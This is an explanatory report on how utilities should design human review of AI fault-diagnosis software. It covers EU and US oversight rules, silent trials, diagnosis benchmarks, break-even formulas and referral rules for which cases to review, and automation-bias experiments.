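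The EU AI Act is binding law. Its list of high-risk uses of AI, in Annex III, includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

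Software that closes a valve when gas pressure collapses would very probably qualify, while a chatbot that explains bills would not. Advisory tools are less clear-cut. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, so a company might argue that its software only prepares a decision that the operator makes. That argument is weak if operators nearly always follow the software's advice. A utility that wants to rely on it should at least know how often its operators do not follow the advice.

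Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to do what this table lists, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What Article 14 requires | Example on the gas main |
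|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems | The operator knows that the software tends to miss small leaks far from a sensor. |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes cases where the software was confident and wrong. |
| Interpret the output correctly | The operator knows that a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of a leak. |
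| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The operator can keep a valve open despite a leak diagnosis. |
| Intervene or stop the system | One command halts an automatic shutdown sequence. |

Article 26 also requires the utility to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A utility that builds its own system must meet the provider's duties as well.

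Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action on a gas main or a power line. A system that acts immediately can comply if someone can watch it and step in, although that ability is of little use when the action is over in a tenth of a second.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments passed that year moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already in service by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an old leak classifier could remain outside the rules for years.

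### What American regulators require

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in control rooms. NERC, which writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, published a non-binding white paper in 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. NERC's older standards have more practical effect. The people who run the transmission grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, and Choi's presentation lists whether an AI system would need one as an open question. According to Kroposki's slides, NERC's cybersecurity rules do not currently allow cloud services, so the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on a company's own machines, even on a laptop. This rules out most of the strongest commercial models unless their developers let utilities host them.

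The NERC certificate covers only the operator. An operator can pass the exam without ever having had to reject a confident but wrong software recommendation.

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year. The reports will cover which types of AI companies use and how they use them, and the commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The order covers gas and water as well as electricity, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file their first reports. National Grid said it would provide an inventory of its AI.

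On October 13, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's utility regulator to open a review of utilities' use of AI. They want each utility to disclose every AI system it uses, its purpose, the policies that govern it and the level of human oversight, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. The review would cover uses from storm response to the running of power plants and water treatment. As their main evidence of harm, they say that recent California wildfires were ten times bigger than an AI forecast used by a utility there. An operator reviewing such a forecast would have had little to check it against, so the example is a better argument for testing models than for adding reviewers.

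Arizona has opened a docket on AI too. EE Power's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* recommends that utilities record every retraining of a model as carefully as a change to a protective relay's settings. It also recommends a full inventory of their AI systems, because vendors build AI into products and many executives don't know how much of it their company runs. Utilities need that inventory to assign a reviewer to every system.

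The value of the disclosures will depend on how the questions are worded. A utility asked for its "level of human oversight" can truthfully answer that an operator approves every recommendation, but that doesn't show whether the operator catches most errors or approves everything without checking.

### Whether a duty of oversight improves decisions

The best-known case against such rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that officials remain free to disagree with the software, and some called for "meaningful" human input. Green objects that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, whereas the research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often fail to correct it.

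If so, the rules may do harm, because a requirement for human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the blame falls on the person at the screen instead of on those who built or bought it. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. On the gas main, that person would be an operator who has 30 seconds to approve each leak diagnosis, sees only the software's conclusion, and has to explain afterwards why a house exploded.

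The policies Green reviewed mostly concern decisions about people, such as whether a defendant should stay in jail. It can take years to learn whether those predictions were right, and sometimes no one ever does. A gas crew can often learn the same day whether a diagnosis was right. Operators therefore get better feedback than judges, and their employer can measure how well they review. This weakens the claim that oversight can't work in a control room, but a rule requiring oversight still doesn't show that it works. TenneT's operators might be excellent reviewers, but neither Article 14 nor the published user study would show whether they are.

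One reply is for the rule to require a test of performance rather than just a reviewer. A utility would have to show that, under realistic conditions, its reviewers catch at least a stated share of wrong diagnoses and reject no more than a stated share of right ones. Green's own proposal goes part of the way. It would have agencies present evidence that their planned oversight works, and let the public examine that evidence before the system is used. The EU Act could support a similar reading, because Article 14 calls for people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", and it is hard to see how a company could demonstrate that without measuring it.

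Testing reviewers on real cases can take a long time. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has only about a 4% chance of catching 14 in a row, so a clean run of 14 is fair evidence of a higher catch rate. Similar evidence for a rate above 95% requires 59 in a row. If 5% of the software's diagnoses are wrong, 59 errors will turn up in roughly 1,200 cases. If only 1% are wrong, it takes about 5,900 cases, and a small water company might wait years for that many. It would have to test its staff on made-up cases instead, but it could make them too easy, and operators might recognize them as tests.

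One advantage of a performance test over a plain duty of oversight is that a utility can fail it. If its reviewers missed most of the software's errors, the utility would have to give them better evidence or more time, or reduce what the software may do. If the results showed that review made decisions worse, the utility would have grounds to ask the regulator to let it remove the reviewer, whereas a rule that only requires a person would oblige it to keep one.

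## Working out which diagnoses a person should review

To decide which diagnoses a person should check, a utility needs to know how often the software is wrong and how often its operators would notice the errors. It has to measure both using its own network and staff, and can do most of this before the software influences any equipment.

### Running the system silently first

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software receives live data and records its diagnoses, but the operators don't see them and work as before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after tests on stored cases, stress tests in a simulator and a replay in a digital twin. A limited live deployment follows, and full deployment comes only after the company has tested its monitoring and its way of switching back. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell utilities to start on test equipment and move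 into production only after enough testing.

Live running exposes problems that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment with upgrades to AI systems that control a body, such as a robot. Tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the problems caught before activation, and silent running found the other 40%. One kind of problem, instability when the software retried a failed step, appeared only under live timing. A leak detector might have similar trouble with readings that arrive late, and testing it on tidy archived data would not reveal this.

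Serious faults are rare, so the utility should also replay old ones, but old records contain hindsight. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built a test from incident reports published by five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. Engineers had written the reports after solving the problems, so the researchers had to delete sentences that gave away the cause. Two people then separately marked which text in each report gave the summary, cause and remedy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was about 0.9 for three services but only about 0.64 for the other two. A utility should take the same care with its repair notes, because a score of 95% for the software means little if two engineers disagree about the cause of one fault in ten.

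The accuracy of the existing method needs to be measured too. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the Texas grid operator's fixed rules for spotting errors in market prices could leave some undetected for over six months. Software that missed a tenth of those errors might still be a great improvement.

How often the software agrees with staff is a poor measure of its performance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a year-long silent trial in a social service. In September 2022, a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, while the existing process for awarding rental assistance continued without it. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. The list overlapped little with the people the existing process was helping, so scoring the model by its agreement with that process would have made it look useless.

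If neither the software nor the operator suspects a leak in a gas main, no crew checks the pipe, and a leak that both missed won't appear in the results until someone smells it. The utility should therefore send a crew with a gas detector to check a small random sample of the pressure drops that both considered harmless.

A silent trial can score the software and the operators separately, but not together, because the operators never see the software's diagnoses. To score them together, the utility can replay recorded cases in a training simulator, showing each case to some operators with the software's diagnosis and to others without it. Suppose it does this with 200 past pressure drops. The table compares the software with the operators who worked without its diagnoses.

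| | Operators right | Operators wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 150 | 30 |
| **Software wrong** | 12 | 8 |

The software is right 90% of the time and the operators 81%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would raise accuracy to 96%. The operators, working on their own, correctly diagnosed 12 of the 20 cases the software got wrong, so they are unlikely to catch much more than 60% of its errors unless seeing its answer helps them think. They may well catch fewer, since a confident wrong answer can sway people.

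Suppose the operators who did see the diagnoses corrected eight of the 20 wrong ones and rejected four of the 180 right ones. Together, the operators and the system would be right 92% of the time. Another team could also reach 92% by correcting 14 and rejecting ten, and it would be better where a wrong diagnosis is dangerous and an override has minor consequences. The utility should therefore record corrected errors and wrongful overrides separately.

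### How accurate automated diagnosis is now

Published results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, partly because models have improved and partly because the tests measure different things. In January 2025, the best system on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a set of 335 failures in business software, found the full cause of 11.34% of them. By late October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 had each found the cause in all 108 trials of Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*. In some of that test's scenarios, one faulty code change is mixed in with dozens of harmless ones, and in others no code change is at fault. Edge Delta sells AI for this kind of work, but the test isn't easy for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was right in only 29% of the trials in which no code change was at fault.

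GPT-6 Astra does much worse on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, which requires models to identify every component that contributed to a failure in a cloud system. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%. GPT-6 Astra is outside the top three, so it scores no more than 52.5%. Models lose marks for blaming components that played no part, so these percentages are not shares of correct diagnoses. The best score is rising quickly here too, from 47% in May (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

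An average can also hide a kind of fault that the software never gets right. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them now superseded, on 754 faults in two sample applications. The best model on each application named both the faulty component and the fault type in 78% of cases on one and 68% on the other. On the second application, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which mostly involved poor performance and gave no explicit error. On the first, it found the right component 86% of the time but identified both the component and the fault type only 68% of the time. A gas company using software like that would often send a crew to the right regulator station with the wrong parts.

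In telecoms, models trained for a particular diagnostic task have scored much higher than general ones. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, simulated drops in download speed and asked models to choose among eight causes. General reasoning models with open weights scored at most about 34%, while a model trained for the task reached 95.9%. When the researchers shuffled the labels and the order of the tables, their smallest trained model fell from 87.6% to 75.9%, so part of its score probably came from the layout. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, used a different method and reached 94.2% on the same data, but only 64.7% on data from a laboratory 5G network. They have not yet tried it on real operators' incidents.

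Better sensors sometimes improve diagnoses more than better software does. Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, simulated short circuits on three standard models of local power lines. With three voltage sensors, software identified the type of fault in 90–96% of cases. The best classifiers were within about a percentage point of one another, but more precise sensors raised accuracy to 96–99%. Most errors involved high-resistance faults, such as a wire lying on dry ground, which barely change the voltage. A reviewer looking at the same imprecise voltage readings would also struggle with those faults, so a utility should consider buying better sensors before it hires reviewers.

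A utility can't choose a product from these scores alone. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examined three families of tests covering 11 systems and warned engineers against treating the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) used real data from one solar plant and told readers not to expect the same figures elsewhere. The models it tested would also miss many more cases of uniform or intermittent shading than of constant partial shading. A utility needs a separate score for each kind of fault, since it may want to review one kind and leave another to the software.

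### When a person improves on the system

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but that comparison matters less to a utility that could let the software work by itself.

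When people outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. In one bird identification experiment, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The difference may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

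The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than utilities can buy now. If the pattern holds, a person will make results worse in more kinds of work as AI improves. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a later trial that also suggests this, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

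Neither source is conclusive for a control room. In nearly all the pooled experiments, a person made the final decision on every case, whereas a utility can let the software handle some cases and refer others to a person. The doctors had the same written information as GPT-4, but an operator who can phone a technician may have more information than the software.

It would be reasonable to start with the kinds of fault that operators diagnosed better than the software in the silent trial. If the software is clearly better at recognizing faulty regulators and operators are better at recognizing the effects of street works, only faults caused by street works are good candidates for routine review.

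### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier example, only 16% of leak diagnoses were right because real leaks were rare. A much more accurate detector can do even worse if leaks are rarer still. Suppose a gas main has a leak in one hour out of 1,000. The detector catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

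In 100,000 hours, the detector would find 99 of the 100 hours with a leak but raise 999 false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of hours.

When a second check agrees with the first, the diagnosis is much more likely to be correct if the two checks' errors are independent. For example, if a different instrument with the same error rates also indicates a leak, the chance that the leak is real rises from 9% to about 91%. An operator who looks again at the same pressure chart adds much less, because the data that caused the software's error can also mislead the operator.

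The detector is far more likely to be right when it raises no alarm than when it raises one. In an hour without an alarm, the chance of a leak is about one in 99,000. If a company asked its operators to review every hour equally, they would spend nearly all their time on hours without a leak.

### What one review is worth

Whether a person should review a diagnosis depends on comparing the expected losses with and without a review. If *p* is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong and *W* is the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis, the expected loss without a review is *p* × *W*.

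Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *W*. With one, it is

*p* × (1 − *c*) × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* + *k*

The difference is the value of one review:

*p* × *c* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* − *k*

In an invented case, the reviewer catches 60% of wrong diagnoses and overrides 2% of right ones. Acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $2,000, a wrongful override costs $500 and a review costs $10. The table shows the value of a review in this case and in some variations of it.

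| Chance the diagnosis is wrong | Change to the example | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | $28.40 gain |
| 1% | None | $7.90 loss |
| 4% | Catch rate of 10% | $11.60 loss |
| 0.01% | Wrong diagnosis costs $1 million | About $40 gain |
| 0.01% | Wrong diagnosis and wrongful override each cost $1 million | About $19,900 loss |

The break-even point is where the value is zero:

*p* = (*k* + *f* × *R*) / (*c* × *W* + *f* × *R*)

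In the original example this is 20/1,210, or about 1.65%.

The third row shows that at an error rate of 4%, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least about a quarter of the errors. A company that has never measured its catch rate can't know whether its reviews meet that threshold.

The last two rows show that high stakes alone don't justify a review. When a wrong diagnosis costs $1 million and an override only $500, a review pays even if the software errs only once in 10,000 cases. When both cost $1 million, the reviewer's mistakes do far more harm than the software's.

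For the gas main, whether a review is worthwhile depends on the diagnosis. If the software attributes a pressure drop to cold weather and proposes doing nothing, the diagnosis is worth reviewing because an error could leave gas escaping, whereas a wrongful override only sends a technician out needlessly. If the software reports a leak and proposes sending a technician, a wrongful override is the mistake that could leave gas escaping. Suppose a needless visit costs $300 and canceling a necessary one costs $100,000 on average. With the same reviewer, a review is then worthwhile only if more than 92% of the leak reports are false. The detector whose alarms were 91% false falls just short of that threshold. The company could sensibly let reviewers add a visit but not cancel one.

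These dollar figures are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look, especially if someone could die. A company should try the formula with a range of values. If the result changes from a gain to a loss within that range, the company needs better measurements before relying on it.

### Referring the least certain cases

The break-even point applies to each diagnosis separately, so a company can review the doubtful ones and act on the rest without review. The classic rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Software estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis and acts on the most likely one if its probability is high enough; otherwise it refers the case to a person. If the reviewer is perfect, the software should refer a case when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. If a referral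 costs $10 and an error costs $2,000, that threshold is 0.5%, so the software would act alone only when the most likely diagnosis had a probability of at least 99.5%.

Chow proved that if the probabilities are correct, no other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of referrals. But real reviewers make mistakes, so the software should refer fewer cases to them than it would to a perfect reviewer. For the reviewer in the example above, it should refer a case only when the chance that its diagnosis is wrong exceeds 1.65%.

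Referral worked well in Phung and colleagues' simulated grids. To raise its accuracy on the remaining cases to 99%, the software had to refer the least certain 4% of cases on the easiest network, 13% on the next and 16% on the hardest. On the middle network, the least certain tenth of cases contained about 74% of the errors. That works out at about 60 errors in every 100 cases in that tenth, compared with two or three in every 100 of the others. A reviewer given the least certain cases can therefore expect to find errors often, rather than having to search for them among hundreds of correct diagnoses.

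The referred cases were also the hard ones, though. High-resistance faults made up about 20% of all cases but 43–54% of the least certain tenth. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors in these cases than in ordinary ones, so a company should measure the catch rate on referred cases and give reviewers another source of evidence, such as a call to a crew near the line.

**Calibration.** A confidence score is calibrated if the software is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%, and so on for other scores. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks were often overconfident. They also found a simple correction, which rescales the scores by a single number chosen using cases the network hasn't trained on.

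A company that always refers the least certain 10% of cases only needs the scores to rank cases correctly, but one that refers every case with more than a 1.65% chance of error needs the scores to be accurate, which takes a lot of data to check. If the software makes ten mistakes in 500 cases with scores around 98%, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%, a range that includes the 1.65% break-even point.

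LLMs make calibration harder, because the confidence they express in words may not match their accuracy. One alternative is to ask the model several times and refer the case to a person if its answers differ. But in the experiment by Sana and colleagues, taking the majority of four answers raised the best model's accuracy only from 95.9% to 96.2%. Voting would have removed most of the errors if they had been random, so the model was apparently making the same mistakes each time. Disagreement between its answers would therefore have revealed few of them.

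An LLM's explanation is not a safe guide either. *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* (2026) found that under stress, the evidence that models cited could match the correct evidence more closely than the evidence they relied on did. A log of what the software looked up is more useful. Wang and colleagues recorded whether GPT-5 had gathered all the evidence needed to confirm each fault. Their figures imply that when the evidence was complete, its diagnosis was right about 90% of the time on one application and 96% on the other, but only about half the time when it wasn't.

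A gas company could use a similar test by sending a person any leak diagnosis the software made without checking a second sensor. Its figures may differ, because the researchers knew the true fault in advance and could list the evidence for it. The test would refer many diagnoses, since GPT-5's evidence was incomplete in about 60% of cases.

**Learning when to defer.** Chow's rule refers cases based on the software's uncertainty, without accounting for whether a person would do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model to also account for the person's likely errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated referral to the expert as one more possible output of a classifier. Ideally, the classifier then refers a case only when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right.

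Suppose the software is 80% sure about each of two pressure drops. The first is near street works. Operators have the crew's log and are right about such cases 95% of the time. The second is on a remote main, where operators are right 60% of the time. Chow's rule treats the two alike, but a system that has learned when to defer refers only the first. It needs records of operators diagnosing the same cases without its help, which a silent trial provides. Those records go out of date when experienced staff leave or operators get new instruments, and a small water company may never have enough of them.

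### Referring by stakes and novelty

Confidence scores are least reliable for faults that were absent from the software's training data. A classifier usually divides 100% of its confidence among the categories it was trained on, even when the true cause isn't one of them. It separates those categories with boundaries, and a case far from any boundary gets a high score even if it resembles no past case. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*, proved that a common type of neural network can assign almost 100% confidence to its answer when the input is far enough from its training data.

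Suppose a leak classifier can choose only between leaks, cold weather and faulty regulators. If a crew connects a sensing line to the wrong pipe, the readings may look like an extreme case of a faulty regulator, and the classifier may assign that diagnosis a 99% probability. A "none of these" category helps only if the training data includes enough unusual cases. Edge Delta's results suggest that the best LLMs have become good at recognizing when a problem has none of the obvious causes, at least in software.

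The software therefore needs a separate test for novelty that doesn't use the confidence score. It can measure how far a case is from the nearest past case and refer it to a person if the distance is unusually large. The utility can also set simpler triggers, referring every diagnosis on a main that it replaced within the past year, every fault type with fewer than 30 confirmed cases, and every diagnosis made while a sensor is out of service. In Phung and colleagues' simulations, losing one of three sensors lowered accuracy by 3–8 percentage points, and losing two left it at 68–80% on average.

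The break-even formula can take the stakes into account. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the software should refer a case when its chance of error is above 15% if a mistake costs $200, above about 0.17% if it costs $20,000, and above about 0.003% if it costs $1 million. Nobody could verify an estimate as low as the last one, since it would take about 90,000 correct diagnoses in a row to show that the error rate was so low.

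For the most serious actions, it is better to refer every case to a person, however confident the system is, provided that there is time and that overriding a right diagnosis would do much less harm than acting on a wrong one. Shutting off the gas to a hospital because of a slow fall in pressure would meet both conditions if a crew could reach the site within minutes, but closing a valve on a main that has just ruptured would meet neither.

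### Fitting referrals to the reviewers' hours

Every referral rule creates work, and a control room has limited staff. If an operator can spend two hours of a shift on reviews and each review takes six minutes, the operator can review 20 cases. If the software refers 60 cases, either 40 will wait or the operator will hurry through all 60 and catch fewer errors.

When reviewers are short of time, the company should rank cases by the value of a review per minute. Suppose one diagnosis has a 30% chance of being wrong and the costs in the example above. A six-minute review of it is worth about $343, or $57 a minute. Another diagnosis has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would cost $50,000 and the review would take 20 minutes. That review is worth about $557, but only $28 a minute, so the company gains more by reviewing the first kind first. Cases in which someone could be hurt should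 still come before both, because the company is unlikely to have put a reliable dollar value on the injury.

Faults also tend to occur in clusters. If a storm caused 300 faults on Phung and colleagues' hardest network, a rule that referred 16% of them would produce 48 referrals, or nearly five hours of review at six minutes each. The storm might also knock out sensors and produce unfamiliar faults, which would increase the share that needed review when operators were busiest. A limit of 20 referrals a shift would keep the work manageable, but more doubtful diagnoses would go unreviewed on the worst days.

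The company can test its rule by replaying the busiest day in its records and counting the referrals. If there are too many, it can call in a second reviewer during storms or stop referring diagnoses that lead only to a site visit. It could also reduce what the software may do without approval until the backlog clears, though this helps only if the software can take some safe action in the meantime.

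Reviewers should spend a few of their hours on a random sample of the diagnoses that the software rates as high-confidence. If they see only the low-confidence ones, the company won't find out how often the high-confidence ones are wrong, and it will need that error rate before it can safely reduce review.

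## Designing the review so that wrong diagnoses are caught

An operator can receive the right cases and still approve wrong diagnoses. Psychologists in Berlin studied how this happens, using a simulated process plant and a diagnostic aid that occasionally made a mistake. The participants were engineering students, but their task resembled that of a gas main operator. When an alarm went off, software named the cause, and the participants could check the readings before acting.

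### The Berlin experiments

The plant was a spacecraft's life-support system, in which a valve might leak or stick, or a sensor might fail. Before ordering a repair, participants could click to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each for ten seconds at a time. They also had two small side tasks. The researchers had spent hours training them to diagnose faults by hand and had warned them that the aid could be wrong.

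Each reading stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones each participant had opened. They worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, and counted a check as complete only if the participant had opened all the readings for that diagnosis.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reported two of the experiments. In the first, 42 students had the aid and 14 worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, and the students using it ordered the right repair almost every time, while those without it did so about 91% of the time. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for a trained student to interpret.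 The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis, although it mattered a great deal in the meta-analysis led by Onnasch.

Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to detect it. They spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

The second experiment, with 88 students, examined why people followed a wrong diagnosis. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven participants followed the diagnosis, six of them after an incomplete check. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although it was far too low. Only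 one person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Five people are too few to show how common it is, but the results of the first experiment also suggest that it happens. A utility therefore can't assume that an operator took in the pressure chart just because a record shows that the operator opened it.

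Seeing the aid make a mistake helped students avoid following a later wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, only two followed the later one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. But only some kinds of mistake have this effect. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which the aid failed to report two of ten faults during one group's training. The other group was only told that failures were possible.

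When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the group that had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced them. That one experience was enough to teach the first group, and the two groups did about equally well the next time the aid missed a fault. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the participants followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Experiencing missed faults had made people watch the plant more closely between alarms, but it had not made them check diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more, but did not make them watch more closely for faults the aid had missed.

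| Experiment | Participants | Adequate checking | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 students | Opening every relevant reading | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 students with the aid | Opening two to four necessary readings, plus two test adjustments for the hardest faults | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 students | The same | 9 of 44 who had never seen the aid fail, 2 of 44 who had |

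An operator who once learned of a leak from a resident's phone call may watch the gas main's pressure more closely afterwards, but still accept the software's diagnosis that cold weather caused a drop in pressure.

A wrong diagnosis also does more damage than a missing one. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people a diagnostic aid for another simulated process. The aid was correct for several trials, then gave one group no advice and the other wrong advice. People without advice took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The researchers conclude that an aid should show when it is less confident. A utility could go further and have the software withhold doubtful diagnoses, so that the operator starts from the readings.

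### Studies with newer AI

Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

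Even so, their estimates were closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Similarly, software that improves operators' estimates of how much gas is escaping could still push more cases to the wrong side of the threshold for sending a crew. But nobody in the study repeated the estimates without AI, so some of the 67 switches may have been ordinary variation.

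The pathologists also showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have seen. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. A pathologist who had estimated 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at around 30%. With a ten-second countdown, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. When pathologists abandoned a right answer, their new estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The countdown did not make them abandon right answers more often.

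In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered written questions, saw an LLM's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a doctor had been right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. The model was Llama-4 Scout, which is far behind the best models now. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes might be more convincing.

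The harm from reviewers adopting an AI's mistakes can be very small if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists made an error by adopting its mistake in only 12 of those 120.

These percentages can't be applied directly to a control room. The students met a wrong diagnosis within a few hours, whereas an operator might meet one a month, and doctors answering a written question can't phone a crew as an operator can. But students and specialists made the same kind of mistake, with a scripted aid and with modern AI. Some of them gave up a judgment they could make correctly alone, even with contrary evidence in front of them. A utility should expect its operators to do this too until its own tests show otherwise.

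### Poor judgment or easy acceptance

Two reviewers can miss the same number of wrong diagnoses even if only one of them can tell wrong diagnoses from right ones, because that reviewer may reject a diagnosis only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. Signal detection theory separates poor ability to tell diagnoses apart from reluctance to reject them. It assumes that each diagnosis produces some amount of doubt in the reviewer, usually more if the diagnosis is wrong, and that the reviewer rejects it when the doubt passes a threshold.

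The calculation needs the catch rate *c* and the share *f* of right diagnoses that the reviewer overrides:

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

*b* = −[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The value *d′* measures how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong diagnoses from right ones, and 0 means guessing. The value *b* measures how far the reviewer leans toward accepting diagnoses, and it is negative if they lean toward rejecting them.

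The reviewer in the earlier cost example caught 60% of wrong diagnoses and overrode 2% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.3 and a *b* of about 0.9. Another reviewer might also catch 60% of wrong diagnoses but override 55% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of only about 0.13, barely better than chance.

The best threshold depends on the costs. If *p* is the chance that a diagnosis is wrong, *W* the loss from acting on a wrong one and *R* the loss from a wrongful override, the best value is

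*b* = ln[((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*R* / *W*)] / *d′*

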